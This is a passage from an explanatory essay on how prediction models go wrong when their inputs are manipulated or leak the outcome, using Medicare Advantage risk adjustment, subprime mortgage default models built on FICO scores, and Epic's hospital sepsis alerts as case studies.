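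How much accuracy the model loses when a diagnosis is removed depends on what remains in it. If most people with that diagnosis also have other recorded illnesses, the coefficients of those illnesses will pick up much of the cost. If the diagnosis is the only sign of an expensive condition, the model cannot make up for its removal. The effect on payments also depends on who was recording the code. If some insurers use it far more freely than doctors in traditional Medicare do, it predicts spending less well among those insurers' members than it did in the data CMS used to fit the model.

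Geruso has suggested reducing the weight of the most easily manipulated conditions rather than removing them. Frankel and Kartik gave lenders similar advice. If CMS halves the weight of the code in the example, to $1,875, and raises the amount for age to $5,625, the total for traditional Medicare stays correct. The payment errors for the three plans add up to $62,500, compared with $125,000 at full weight and $100,000 with the code removed. With more plans like B and fewer like C, removing the code would produce smaller errors than halving its weight. CMS would therefore need to know how freely insurers use each code and how much illness it reveals.

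### Excluding chart reviews without a visit

For 2027, CMS kept the list of features but restricted where their values can come from. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), published in April, excludes diagnoses that come from unlinked chart reviews, meaning those the insurer has not tied to a particular visit or service. CMS made an exception for members who have switched from another Medicare Advantage insurer, since the new insurer may not have the old visit records. CMS expects this change and the exclusion of diagnoses from audio-only appointments to save a total of $6.84 billion in 2027.

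The rule makes unsupported diagnoses easier to catch, because Medicare accepts only diagnoses from face-to-face visits and cannot check whether an unlinked record came from one. It also makes insurers' data more like the traditional Medicare data behind the model, which includes no chart reviews. However, it still allows diagnoses from linked chart reviews, which supplied two-thirds of the diagnoses added through chart reviews in 2022, according to KFF.

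The rule's savings will depend on how many records insurers can link. CMS examined 88.8 million unlinked records from 2023 and could not match about 85 percent of them to a visit with the same member and billing provider within three days. MedPAC looked only for a visit by the same member on the same dates, and found one for 80 percent of the records. It therefore expects insurers to link most of them and the rule to save much less than CMS estimates. CMS replies that the rule is meant to produce reliable data rather than a particular reduction in scores.

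Insurers could also obtain the same diagnoses in other ways. Fiedler suggests that they might pay doctors to record more diagnoses at each visit, which would make chart reviews unnecessary. If CMS also excluded diagnoses from health risk assessments, insurers could encourage members to make extra visits. These responses would take up doctors' and patients' time, and Fiedler thinks they could cost more than the reviews and assessments they replaced. He also cites evidence that diagnoses from chart reviews and assessments contain some useful information about members' health, so excluding them could make it harder to compensate insurers whose members really are sicker.

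### Postponing the refitted model

In the same announcement, CMS shelved a plan to refit V28 on newer data. The features would have stayed the same, but the coefficients would have come from 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending instead of 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. CMS said insurers needed more time to adjust to V28, but acknowledged that a risk model becomes less accurate as it ages. Payments to insurers will rise by an average of 2.48 percent in 2027, or more than $13 billion, according to a press release from CMS (2026).

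Newer data would have caused a different problem. Spending on skin substitutes, which are products for treating wounds, rose from about $1 billion in 2021 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and CMS expects it to fall sharply after a price change. Refitting the model would have built the 2024 prices into the weight for skin conditions as a lasting cost, raising it by 42.9 percent. When CMS repeated the calculation with the prices cut by 90 percent, the weight rose by only 9.5 percent. MedPAC supported refitting but asked CMS to consider correcting these prices first. The correction would have changed average Medicare Advantage scores by only 0.1 percent, so it mattered mainly for plans with many members who have skin conditions.

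CMS found that the other changes happened mainly because doctors in traditional Medicare now record more diagnoses too. The weights for lung and kidney conditions would each have fallen by about 14 percent. A code predicts less extra spending if the newly recorded cases are mostly mild.

But refitting the model, even every year, would not have shown CMS how insurers code. Unlike a lender that retrains on its own applicants, CMS fits its model on data from traditional Medicare, which don't include insurers' chart reviews and assessments.

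CMS is therefore considering fitting the model on insurers' own records instead. In the table, this change produces the correct payment for plans B and C, because the model learns from members whose illnesses are all on record. Plan A, which records only half its cases, loses $100,000. Each extra code is worth $5,000 instead of $3,750, so insurers have more reason to add codes.

Fiedler doubts that the change would reduce overpayments. Medicare scales its scores so that the average in traditional Medicare is 1. If it still did this in the example, it would multiply every payment in the last row by 1.2, and plan B would receive $720,000. The overpayment would rise from 12.5 to 20 percent, though it could fall with other patterns of illness. The legal minimum cut of 5.9 percent also applies only until CMS adopts a model based on insurers' own data, and Fiedler warns that CMS might then find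 it harder to justify an adequate cut.

### Features that are harder to add

CMS could also use features that insurers cannot change by searching old records. One proposal would infer a member's health entirely from the care they receive. Fiedler thinks this could do more harm than the present system, because an insurer could get higher payments by encouraging unnecessary treatment. Most of today's coding efforts do not directly affect patients' care. He prefers to add a few services that doctors are unlikely to provide without good reason. The risk model for individual and small-group insurance already uses certain prescription drugs in this way, which has modestly improved its predictions.

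Medicare could also pay part of the cost of the most expensive members directly and use diagnoses only to predict the rest. Each code would then matter less, but insurers would have less incentive to control spending on those members. Insurers might also agree to pay hospitals higher prices for those members' care in return for lower prices on other care. Fiedler suggests preventing this by calculating the costs at traditional Medicare's prices, whatever the insurer paid.

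## Credit scores in mortgage default models

In US mortgage lending before 2008, credit scores became misleading because lenders checked the things they left out less carefully. Few people seem to have tampered with the scores themselves. In Medicare, by contrast, insurers alter the feature directly by adding diagnosis codes to their members' records, which raises the payments they receive.

### One number for a borrowing history

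A credit score condenses a person's borrowing history into one number. The most common in the United States is the FICO score, which credit bureaus calculate with software from the Fair Isaac Corporation. The inputs include the types of credit a person uses and how much they owe. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800. A higher score means a lower estimated chance of trouble, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. Mortgage lenders use the score, which is itself the output of a model, as a feature in another model.

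Even when every record is correct, a FICO credit score is an imperfect proxy for mortgage risk. It ignores income and assets, and it covers only the next two years, while a mortgage can last for 30. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) cites research showing that FICO scores are about 25 percent worse at predicting mortgage defaults over three to five years.

Mortgage default models combined the credit score with other recorded facts, such as the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). Rating agencies used such models to judge mortgage-backed securities. A firm creates these securities by pooling many mortgages and selling investors the right to the borrowers' payments, which is called securitization. The investors bear the losses if borrowers default, but they never meet the borrowers and see only what the lender recorded.

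### Fitting a model before the boom

Rajan and colleagues studied securitized subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. Subprime mortgages are loans to borrowers with recent credit problems, and the share of them that lenders sold to investors rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent over that decade.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold an average of about 35 percent of subprime loans. The model predicted default within two years from the FICO score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether it had a penalty for early repayment. Each feature had a separate weight for "low-documentation" loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income. The researchers then used the same weights to predict defaults on later loans.

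| Year of loan | Average FICO score | Predicted defaults (%) | Actual defaults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9 | 11.9 |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| 2005 | 639 | 6.4 | 21.1 |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7 | 33.2 |

The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew from 4 percentage points to more than 25. Between 2001 and 2004 its predicted default rate halved, partly because average credit scores were rising. Falling interest rates probably contributed too, since the loan's interest rate was also a feature. The data may understate the 2006 error because they end in May 2008, before some 2006 loans were two years old.

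The model's errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. For 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller when the borrower's score was 70 points higher.

Retraining removed less than half of the error. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model on all earlier years, the error fell from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans. A real lender would have done worse, because the model for 2006 loans used the two-year outcomes of 2005 loans, which nobody knew until 2007.

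As a check, the researchers repeated the exercise within the early period. Models fitted to low-documentation loans from before 1999 and before 2000 predicted the next year's defaults with errors of about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance.

### Why the same score came to mean a riskier borrower

A lender can learn things that no database records. A loan officer might find out that an applicant's job is about to end, or that an appraiser has exaggerated the value of a house. Economists call this soft information, as opposed to hard information such as a credit score, which an outsider can verify.

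Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and want the same loan. Eighty of them have a 5 percent chance of defaulting, while the other 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 50 percent chance. A lender that interviews everyone and rejects those 20 will have 4 defaults on 80 loans, or 5 percent. A lender that skips the interviews will have 14 defaults on 100 loans. Even though every score is correct, a model fitted to the first lender's records will predict a default rate of 5 percent for the second lender's borrowers instead of 14 percent.

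Whether interviews are worthwhile depends on who bears the losses. Suppose a lender loses an average of $10,000 on each risky loan it keeps and earns $1,000 on each one it sells to investors, who choose loans at random. If the lender sells 35 percent of its loans, rejecting a risky applicant saves it 0.65 × $10,000 − 0.35 × $1,000 = $6,150. One applicant in five is risky, so an interview is worth $1,230. If the lender sells 85 percent of its loans, an interview is worth only $130. If interviews cost $300 each, the lender will conduct them in the first case and stop in the second.

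This is a simplified version of the model in Rajan and colleagues' paper. In the paper, investors realise that lenders have stopped checking and pay less for the loans, but the lower price does not lead lenders to resume interviews, because they cannot prove to investors that they conducted them. The problem is therefore that anyone who still uses the old model will predict defaults poorly. Rajan and colleagues describe their result as a Lucas critique of default models.

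Lenders' interest rates are consistent with this account. In 1997, the FICO score and loan-to-value ratio together explained about 3 percent of the variation in rates, which suggests that lenders were also using other information. By 2006, they explained 50 percent. Borrowers with the same score also began to pay more similar rates, and the differences shrank about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones. More accurate credit scores could also have led lenders to rely on them more, but that would not explain why the default model's errors grew.

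The early model's weights may have reflected the lenders' checks. For low-documentation loans, a higher loan-to-value ratio predicted slightly lower risk. Rajan and colleagues suggest that lenders had examined these borrowers especially carefully, though the interest rate may also have accounted for some of the ratio's effect. If the checks were responsible, the weight would have become wrong as soon as lenders stopped making them.

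### House prices, looser terms and later failures

Falling house prices cannot explain the early errors. They can increase defaults, because an owner who cannot pay can sell at a profit while prices are rising but not after they fall. But national prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, so loans made in 2004 or earlier had two years without such a fall.

For later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the retrained model the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the next two years, which no forecaster had. The error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, so house prices accounted for about 40 percent of the retrained model's error in 2005 and 60 percent in 2006. They could account for more, because a state average misses local crashes.

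Losing soft information should do more damage for low-documentation loans, because a lender without proof of income needs it more. For 2006 loans, the retrained models' error was 20.1 points for low-documentation loans and 9.8 points for fully documented ones. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in much the same postal areas, so local house prices are unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, borrowers who could not prove their income may also have been more vulnerable when prices fell.

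Lenders also loosened their terms. The average loan-to-value ratio rose from 80.5 percent in 1997 to 87 percent in 2006. The model included this ratio, so it could adjust for recorded changes, but only as accurately as its early weights allowed. It could not account for later borrowing against the same house. Securitization also gave lenders cheaper funds, which might have led them to knowingly accept riskier borrowers. Rajan and colleagues argue that lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, making interest rates at each score more varied rather than less.

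In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) raise a more serious challenge. They examined mortgages of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016, including those that banks kept. They fitted models to one year's loans and tested them on loans from each of the other years. Both logistic regression and random forests, a more flexible machine-learning method, could be very inaccurate on those years, including years after 2008, when the private market for mortgage securities had collapsed.

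Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how features relate to later events that cause default, such as job losses and falling house prices. A high loan-to-value ratio matters less if prices then rise. Training on a mixture of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forests. Their results show that a default model can fail without a boom in private securitization, but the results do not rule out lost soft information as a cause of the errors before 2008. Lenders also continued to sell many loans after the crash, mostly to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage buyers.

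### The dispute over a score of 620

Comparing years makes it hard to separate lenders' behaviour from everything else that changed. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) instead compares borrowers on either side of a FICO score of 620. People who score 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, but the paper argues that investors preferred loans to borrowers who scored 620 or above. If so, lenders had less reason to check applicants just above that score.

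Data on more than a million securitized loans from 2001 to 2006 included over twice as many low-documentation loans with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. Despite their higher scores, the loans just above 620 defaulted more often, by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point, or 10 to 25 percent of the average default rate of 5 percent. For fully documented loans, the number of loans jumped at 600 instead, but default rates did not change significantly there.

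Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders checked borrowers with scores above 620 less closely, but dispute the reason. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give borrowers above 660 a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a "particularly detailed" one. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance, and both companies built the cutoffs into software that lenders used even for loans they kept. Lenders may therefore have been following instructions on when a closer look was worth the cost.

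The two explanations make different predictions about the share of loans sold. Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 applicants with scores just below 620 and sells 36 of those loans, then approves 80 of 100 applicants just above 620 and sells 72. The number of sold loans doubles, but the lender sells 90 percent on both sides, so it has the same incentive to check applicants. Keys and colleagues' main data contained only sold loans, so it could not show what share of loans lenders sold.

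Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept. Among 2003–2007 loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, while the share sold fell by 0.6 points. Among loans too large for those companies to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.4 points and the share sold rose by 2 points from about 81 percent.

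Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18 percent of the smaller loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. Keys and colleagues also found that the jump at 620 shrank while laws against abusive lending in Georgia and New Jersey made loans harder to sell, and that it returned after the laws were repealed. Bubb and Kaufman found no effect on the share of loans sold, and they object that the laws also restricted risky lending directly.

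Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) later studied both sold and bank-held loans in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*. They reported that securitization did affect how lenders screened low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and the time taken to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman had found only minor changes in selling time at the cutoffs.

Bubb and Kaufman's evidence makes the jump in defaults at a credit score of 620 a weak basis for blaming securitization. It does not refute Rajan and colleagues' comparison over time, which does not depend on the cutoff. Under either explanation, lenders changed the relationship between score and default by using the score to decide whom to check. Borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below, despite their slightly higher scores, because lenders had examined them less.

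The right remedy depends on the cause. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required firms that make or package mortgages for investors to keep a 5 percent stake in them. In the earlier example, a lender that kept 5 percent of each loan would lose $500 on a risky one but earn $950 from selling the rest, so it would still skip the interview. Buyers can also audit loans, return those that default early or stop buying from careless lenders. Bubb and Kaufman see the wide use of the 620 cutoff as evidence that large buyers could influence how lenders checked applicants.

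### Borrowers who raise their own scores

Borrowers can also weaken the link between a score and default risk. One method is "piggybacking", in which someone pays to become an authorized user of a stranger's well-managed credit card account. The account's history then counts towards the buyer's score, even though an authorized user does not have to pay the account's bills.

Scoring companies cannot simply ignore authorized-user accounts, because federal rules require lenders who assess credit history to consider accounts that a person shares with a spouse (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010, *Credit Where None is Due?*). Card companies generally report all authorized users without saying which are spouses, so a scoring model has to treat a stranger who paid to be added much as it treats a husband or wife. In the journal version, Canner, Brevoort and Avery (2013) warn that piggybacking may help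 people get credit they would not otherwise have qualified for.

The effect of piggybacking on accuracy depends on how many people do it and how risky they are. If 100 people with a score of 700 normally have a 5 percent default rate, and 10 of them are replaced by piggybackers with a 20 percent rate, the group's rate rises to 6.5 percent. By contrast, a lender that stops interviewing applicants can change the risk of everyone it accepts at a given score.

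Rajan and colleagues tested whether manipulated scores could explain their results. A temporary boost should fade after the loan, so they looked for borrowers whose scores fell within six months or a year. These drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the default model's errors were largest for low scores. The drops were also equally common with and without full documentation. The test would miss a boost that lasted, such as one from an account the borrower stayed on, and a score can fall for other reasons. Still, the test does not support the idea that manipulation caused the pattern of errors.

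A scoring company could give less weight to accounts that borrowers can join for a fee, but reweighting would not recover information that loan officers have stopped asking for. To deal with that loss, investors would need to know how the lender had selected its borrowers, or refit the model whenever the selection method changed.

### New scoring rules in 2025

In July 2025 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, a rival to the FICO score, for loans they sell to the two companies. VantageScore 4.0 is based partly on how balances have changed over time, so paying off a card just before applying should help a borrower less than it would with a score that uses only the latest balance.

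Lenders who can choose between two scores separately for each loan may submit whichever one makes the borrower look safer. If the two scores use the same scale and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, the higher score will be about 11 points too high on average. The real effect should be smaller, because both scores use the same credit records and will share many errors. As with applicants who inflate their own features, a simple correction would work only if every lender did this to the same extent.

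In November 2025 Fannie Mae also stopped requiring a minimum score of 620 for loans that its automated underwriting software assesses. The software weighs the borrower's credit record and other risk factors itself. Borrowers at 619 therefore have less to gain from one more point, unless their lender keeps its own minimum. But the change gives lenders no new reason to collect soft information, since the software can assess only what they enter.

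## Doctors' orders in hospital sepsis alerts

Mortgage default models went wrong when lenders stopped gathering information that was not in the models' data. Hospital sepsis models can fail for nearly the opposite reason, because hospital records contain so many traces of what doctors already suspect that a model can score well by reproducing their suspicions. Insurers in Medicare Advantage change records to influence scores, but sepsis models can fail this way without anyone doing so.

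Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Its early signs are vague, and treatment is urgent. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent rise in mortality. An alert can save time only if it reaches staff before they have recognised the illness, so one that arrives after a doctor has ordered antibiotics for sepsis interrupts the doctor without speeding up treatment.

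### What an order reveals

Doctors who suspect sepsis usually order a blood culture to look for bacteria, a lactate test to check whether the body's tissues are getting enough oxygen, and antibiotics. The hospital's software records each order immediately, but the patient often meets the formal criteria for sepsis only later, such as when a laboratory result shows that kidney function has worsened. The order therefore comes before the label and predicts it well. It may also reflect a doctor's observation that the patient is confused or looks grey, even if no other feature captures this.

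Using a doctor's antibiotic order to predict sepsis is label leakage. Some leaking features, such as a billing code for sepsis that a clerk enters after the patient has gone home, would be missing when someone needs the prediction. An antibiotic order is available in time, but an alert based on it is of no use because the doctor who would receive it already suspects an infection. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage more generally as introducing information about the outcome that should not legitimately be available to the model.

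Researchers usually judge sepsis models by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures early for 40 of them, and also for 95 of the other 950 patients. Consider a model whose only feature is whether a doctor has ordered a culture. If we pair each patient who develops sepsis with each who doesn't, the model scores the sepsis patient higher in 72 percent of pairs and gives both patients the same score in another 26 percent. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.85. This high AUROC comes entirely from the doctors' own decisions, so the model gives them no new information. If researchers count only scores from before the orders, all patients have the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

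The feature also depends on the hospital's habits in ordering cultures. If a new policy leads doctors to order them for 380 of the 950 patients without sepsis instead of 95, the AUROC drops from 0.85 to 0.70, although the illness and its symptoms have not changed. Such policy changes are likely, since American quality measures reward hospitals for treating sepsis early.

### The first Epic model

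Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Its features included antibiotic orders.

The training label also depended on what clinicians did. According to the University of Michigan, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Michigan researchers found an AUROC of 0.63 when they used a definition closer to the federal ones and removed alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

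Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the timing more closely in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used the scores the model produced during 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of these stays, or 4.9 percent. They took the highest score from each stay up to a cutoff time, which they varied. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

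| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figure of 0.87 has little practical meaning, because it includes scores from after patients had met the criteria. Researchers more often count only the scores from before that point, which gives 0.62. But in 85 percent of the hospital stays with sepsis, doctors had already ordered a culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids by then. When Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first of these orders, the model did slightly worse than guessing.

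Counting only the scores up to the blood culture order reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while counting only those up to the fluids order reduced it to 0.61. Fewer than a third of sepsis patients had an order for fluids, and it typically came at about the time they met the sepsis criteria, so this cut-off removed few scores.

### Less data or less leakage

A model with less data should do worse even if it doesn't use doctors' orders. A typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders when treatment began and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders on record and compared the two cut-offs within each group. In every group the model did worse before treatment, though the gap was smaller for patients with more data.

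They also built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15, so more than half of the Epic model's loss might have occurred without order features. The remaining 0.06 is only a rough estimate of the effect of leakage, because the models differ in other ways. Nursing scores can also leak suspicion if nurses assess patients more often when they are worried.

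Using each stay's highest score may also have contributed. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours. A longer stay has more scores and so more chances of a high one. Counting only the scores before the first order gives sepsis patients even fewer chances, which might explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the model seldom warned doctors first than of how much it relied on their orders.

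Results from two emergency departments in Houston also suggest that the warnings came late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 2,253 visits in which the patient had sepsis and the model raised an alert. In half of them the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes.

### The second version

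Epic released a second version in 2022. Citing company documents, STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that the new model relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also recommended training it on each hospital's own data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits and stays in four American health systems. The model's AUROC before patients met the criteria ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases the model caught, the median warning before the first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

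Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 26 alerts at three of the four systems, and 35 at Michigan, to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

The first version also did better in this study than in Kamran and colleagues' study, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the criteria. This may be partly because Wong and colleagues included people who visited an emergency department and went home, and it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a fever and low blood pressure. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the second version had an AUROC of 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

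Wong and colleagues also used a different definition of sepsis. They excluded patients who met it within the first hour and had no blood count, because the second version could not score them reliably. This removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. None of this explains why the second version beat the first on the same patients at all four systems, both on scores from before patients met the criteria and on scores from before the first order. The improvement over the first version is therefore more certain than the second version's exact AUROC.

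### A label that requires an order

Wong and colleagues defined sepsis using Sepsis-3, an international standard. In their version, a patient had sepsis if organ function worsened around the time of a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if the patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. The label therefore includes only patients whom doctors eventually treated.

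Suppose a doctor mistakes sepsis for flu and sends the patient home without antibiotics. The patient will be labeled as not having sepsis, and any alert from the model will be scored as a false alarm. Ending the count before the first order removes the doctor's suspicion from the features but not from the label. A model can therefore do well on this test by predicting whom doctors will treat, and its score is little evidence of how well it would detect sepsis in patients they would miss. The label is the wrong one, as when medical spending is used to measure medical need.

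Alerts can also create labels, which is another example of performative prediction. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, such as bleeding. The patient then meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues studied the second version while it was in use and found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests the effect was small. However, the first version had already been raising alerts at all four systems, so those earlier levels could include its effect.

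Dutta and colleagues avoided new effects of this kind by hiding the second version's scores from clinicians. They evaluated it on 198,494 visits and stays at nine Massachusetts General Brigham hospitals in 2024, using three definitions of sepsis. The measured performance of the same scores depended on the definition, with an AUROC of 0.94 for the one used in federal quality reports, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to monitor sepsis.

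They report that the model did not do significantly worse under any definition when they counted only scores from before treatment. This is less reassuring for Sepsis-3, because they dated its start to the first qualifying culture or antibiotic. Their main result therefore already left out most scores from after those orders, so excluding the rest could make little difference.

The date did not depend on lactate tests, and when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Leakage may not account for the whole drop. A measure of how many alerts are correct also rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which could happen if this analysis kept mainly patients ill enough to need a lactate test. Sepsis is more common among such patients, but predicting which of them will develop it is harder.

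### Choosing predictions with hindsight

An evaluation can use information from the future even when no feature does. To give each patient one score, researchers often take the highest score before sepsis began. A nurse looking at a score at 3 pm does not know whether it will be the patient's highest, or whether sepsis will begin that evening.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 31,951 visits and stays at three hospitals near Boston. With one score per patient, the second version had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised about 6 false alerts for each true one. Assessed hour by hour on whether sepsis began in the following eight hours, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and raised 24 false alerts for each true one.

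| Study of the second version (Sepsis-3) | AUROC with one score per patient | AUROC for repeated predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

Tuttle and colleagues' lower figure partly reflects a harder test. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so the model could not score higher just because most sepsis begins soon after arrival. They also used Epic's general version, without training it on local data. Hospitals often silence further alerts for a time after each one to spare their staff. Silencing them for eight hours reduced the AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alarm can silence a later, correct one.

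### Test times and patient numbers

Doctors' orders also predict outcomes other than sepsis. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and predicted whether each would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether a patient had the test on record was associated with the odds of survival. For 174 tests, either the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and for 118 of these the timing predicted survival better than the result.

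Doctors seldom order a white blood cell count at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient, so the time of the test can help predict survival. Among patients tested at 4 am who had a normal result, 85.4 percent survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0 percent survived with an abnormally low result and 91.4 percent with an abnormally high one.

Whether the hour of a test counts as leakage depends on who needs the prediction. An insurer estimating life expectancy might reasonably use it, but a doctor who ordered a test at 4 am learns nothing from a model that treats the hour as a warning sign. A 4 am test would also no longer suggest a worried doctor if the hospital moved its routine blood tests to the early morning.

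Leakage can also occur without a doctor's judgement. In the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, teams had to detect breast cancer from features of X-ray images. The winners, Perlich, Melville and colleagues, reported in *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008) that patients' identification numbers predicted cancer.

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
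| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. One of the tasks was to list as many patients as possible who certainly did not have cancer. On the training data, models without the patient number typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients, while models with it listed around 1,100 before making one.

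Deleting the patient number would not have solved the problem, because a model trained on the 117 image features could still partly work out which number range a patient belonged to, and so how common cancer was in that range. Perlich and colleagues tested these features on only the image regions that were not cancerous and could identify the lowest range with an AUROC of 0.865, perhaps because the images came from different equipment.

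Researchers still check for this fault. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) runs a similar test on newer collections of breast X-rays, using the number in each patient's identifier as a classifier's only feature. It also reports that one public collection, KAU-BCMD, fails a check based on the geometry of its image files.

### Features that software builds

Software that builds features automatically can pick up a leak that nobody has noticed. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) describes a contest to identify hospital patients with pneumonia. The organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the records. If pneumonia was a patient's only diagnosis, this left a record that was marked as medical but contained no diagnosis, which revealed that the patient had pneumonia.

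The winning team found the leak and wrote a feature for it, which by itself reached an AUROC of about 0.84. They also used a program called ACORA, which builds features by combining linked tables. Their full model scored 0.88 with or without the handwritten feature. They concluded that ACORA's features had probably captured the leak somehow, although nobody had set ACORA up to look for it.

An AI agent that writes features, tests them and keeps those that raise the AUROC could make the same mistake many times. Testing on held-out data offers little protection, because those data usually contain the same leak. In the breast cancer competition, the pattern in the patient numbers held in the test data too. A sudden improvement is a better warning sign. In the pneumonia contest, the AUROC of one simple model jumped from 0.80 to 0.88 when the team treated the number of diagnosis codes as a set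 of categories instead of a quantity. This let the model give a separate weight to records with no codes.

Learned features can reveal what a doctor suspected. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a neural network that fills in the results of tests a patient never had, before a second model makes the prediction. According to the paper, which measures how much this contributes, the second model can still partly recover which tests doctors chose to order.

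Dutta and colleagues suggest that future sepsis models could improve by using language models to extract information from clinical notes, such as patient confusion and suspected infection. A nurse's note that a patient seems confused could help if no doctor has acted on it. But a doctor's note about a possible infection leaks the doctor's suspicion to the model, just as an antibiotic order does. Ending the evaluation at the first order would not remove this leak, because the doctor may write the note before placing the order.

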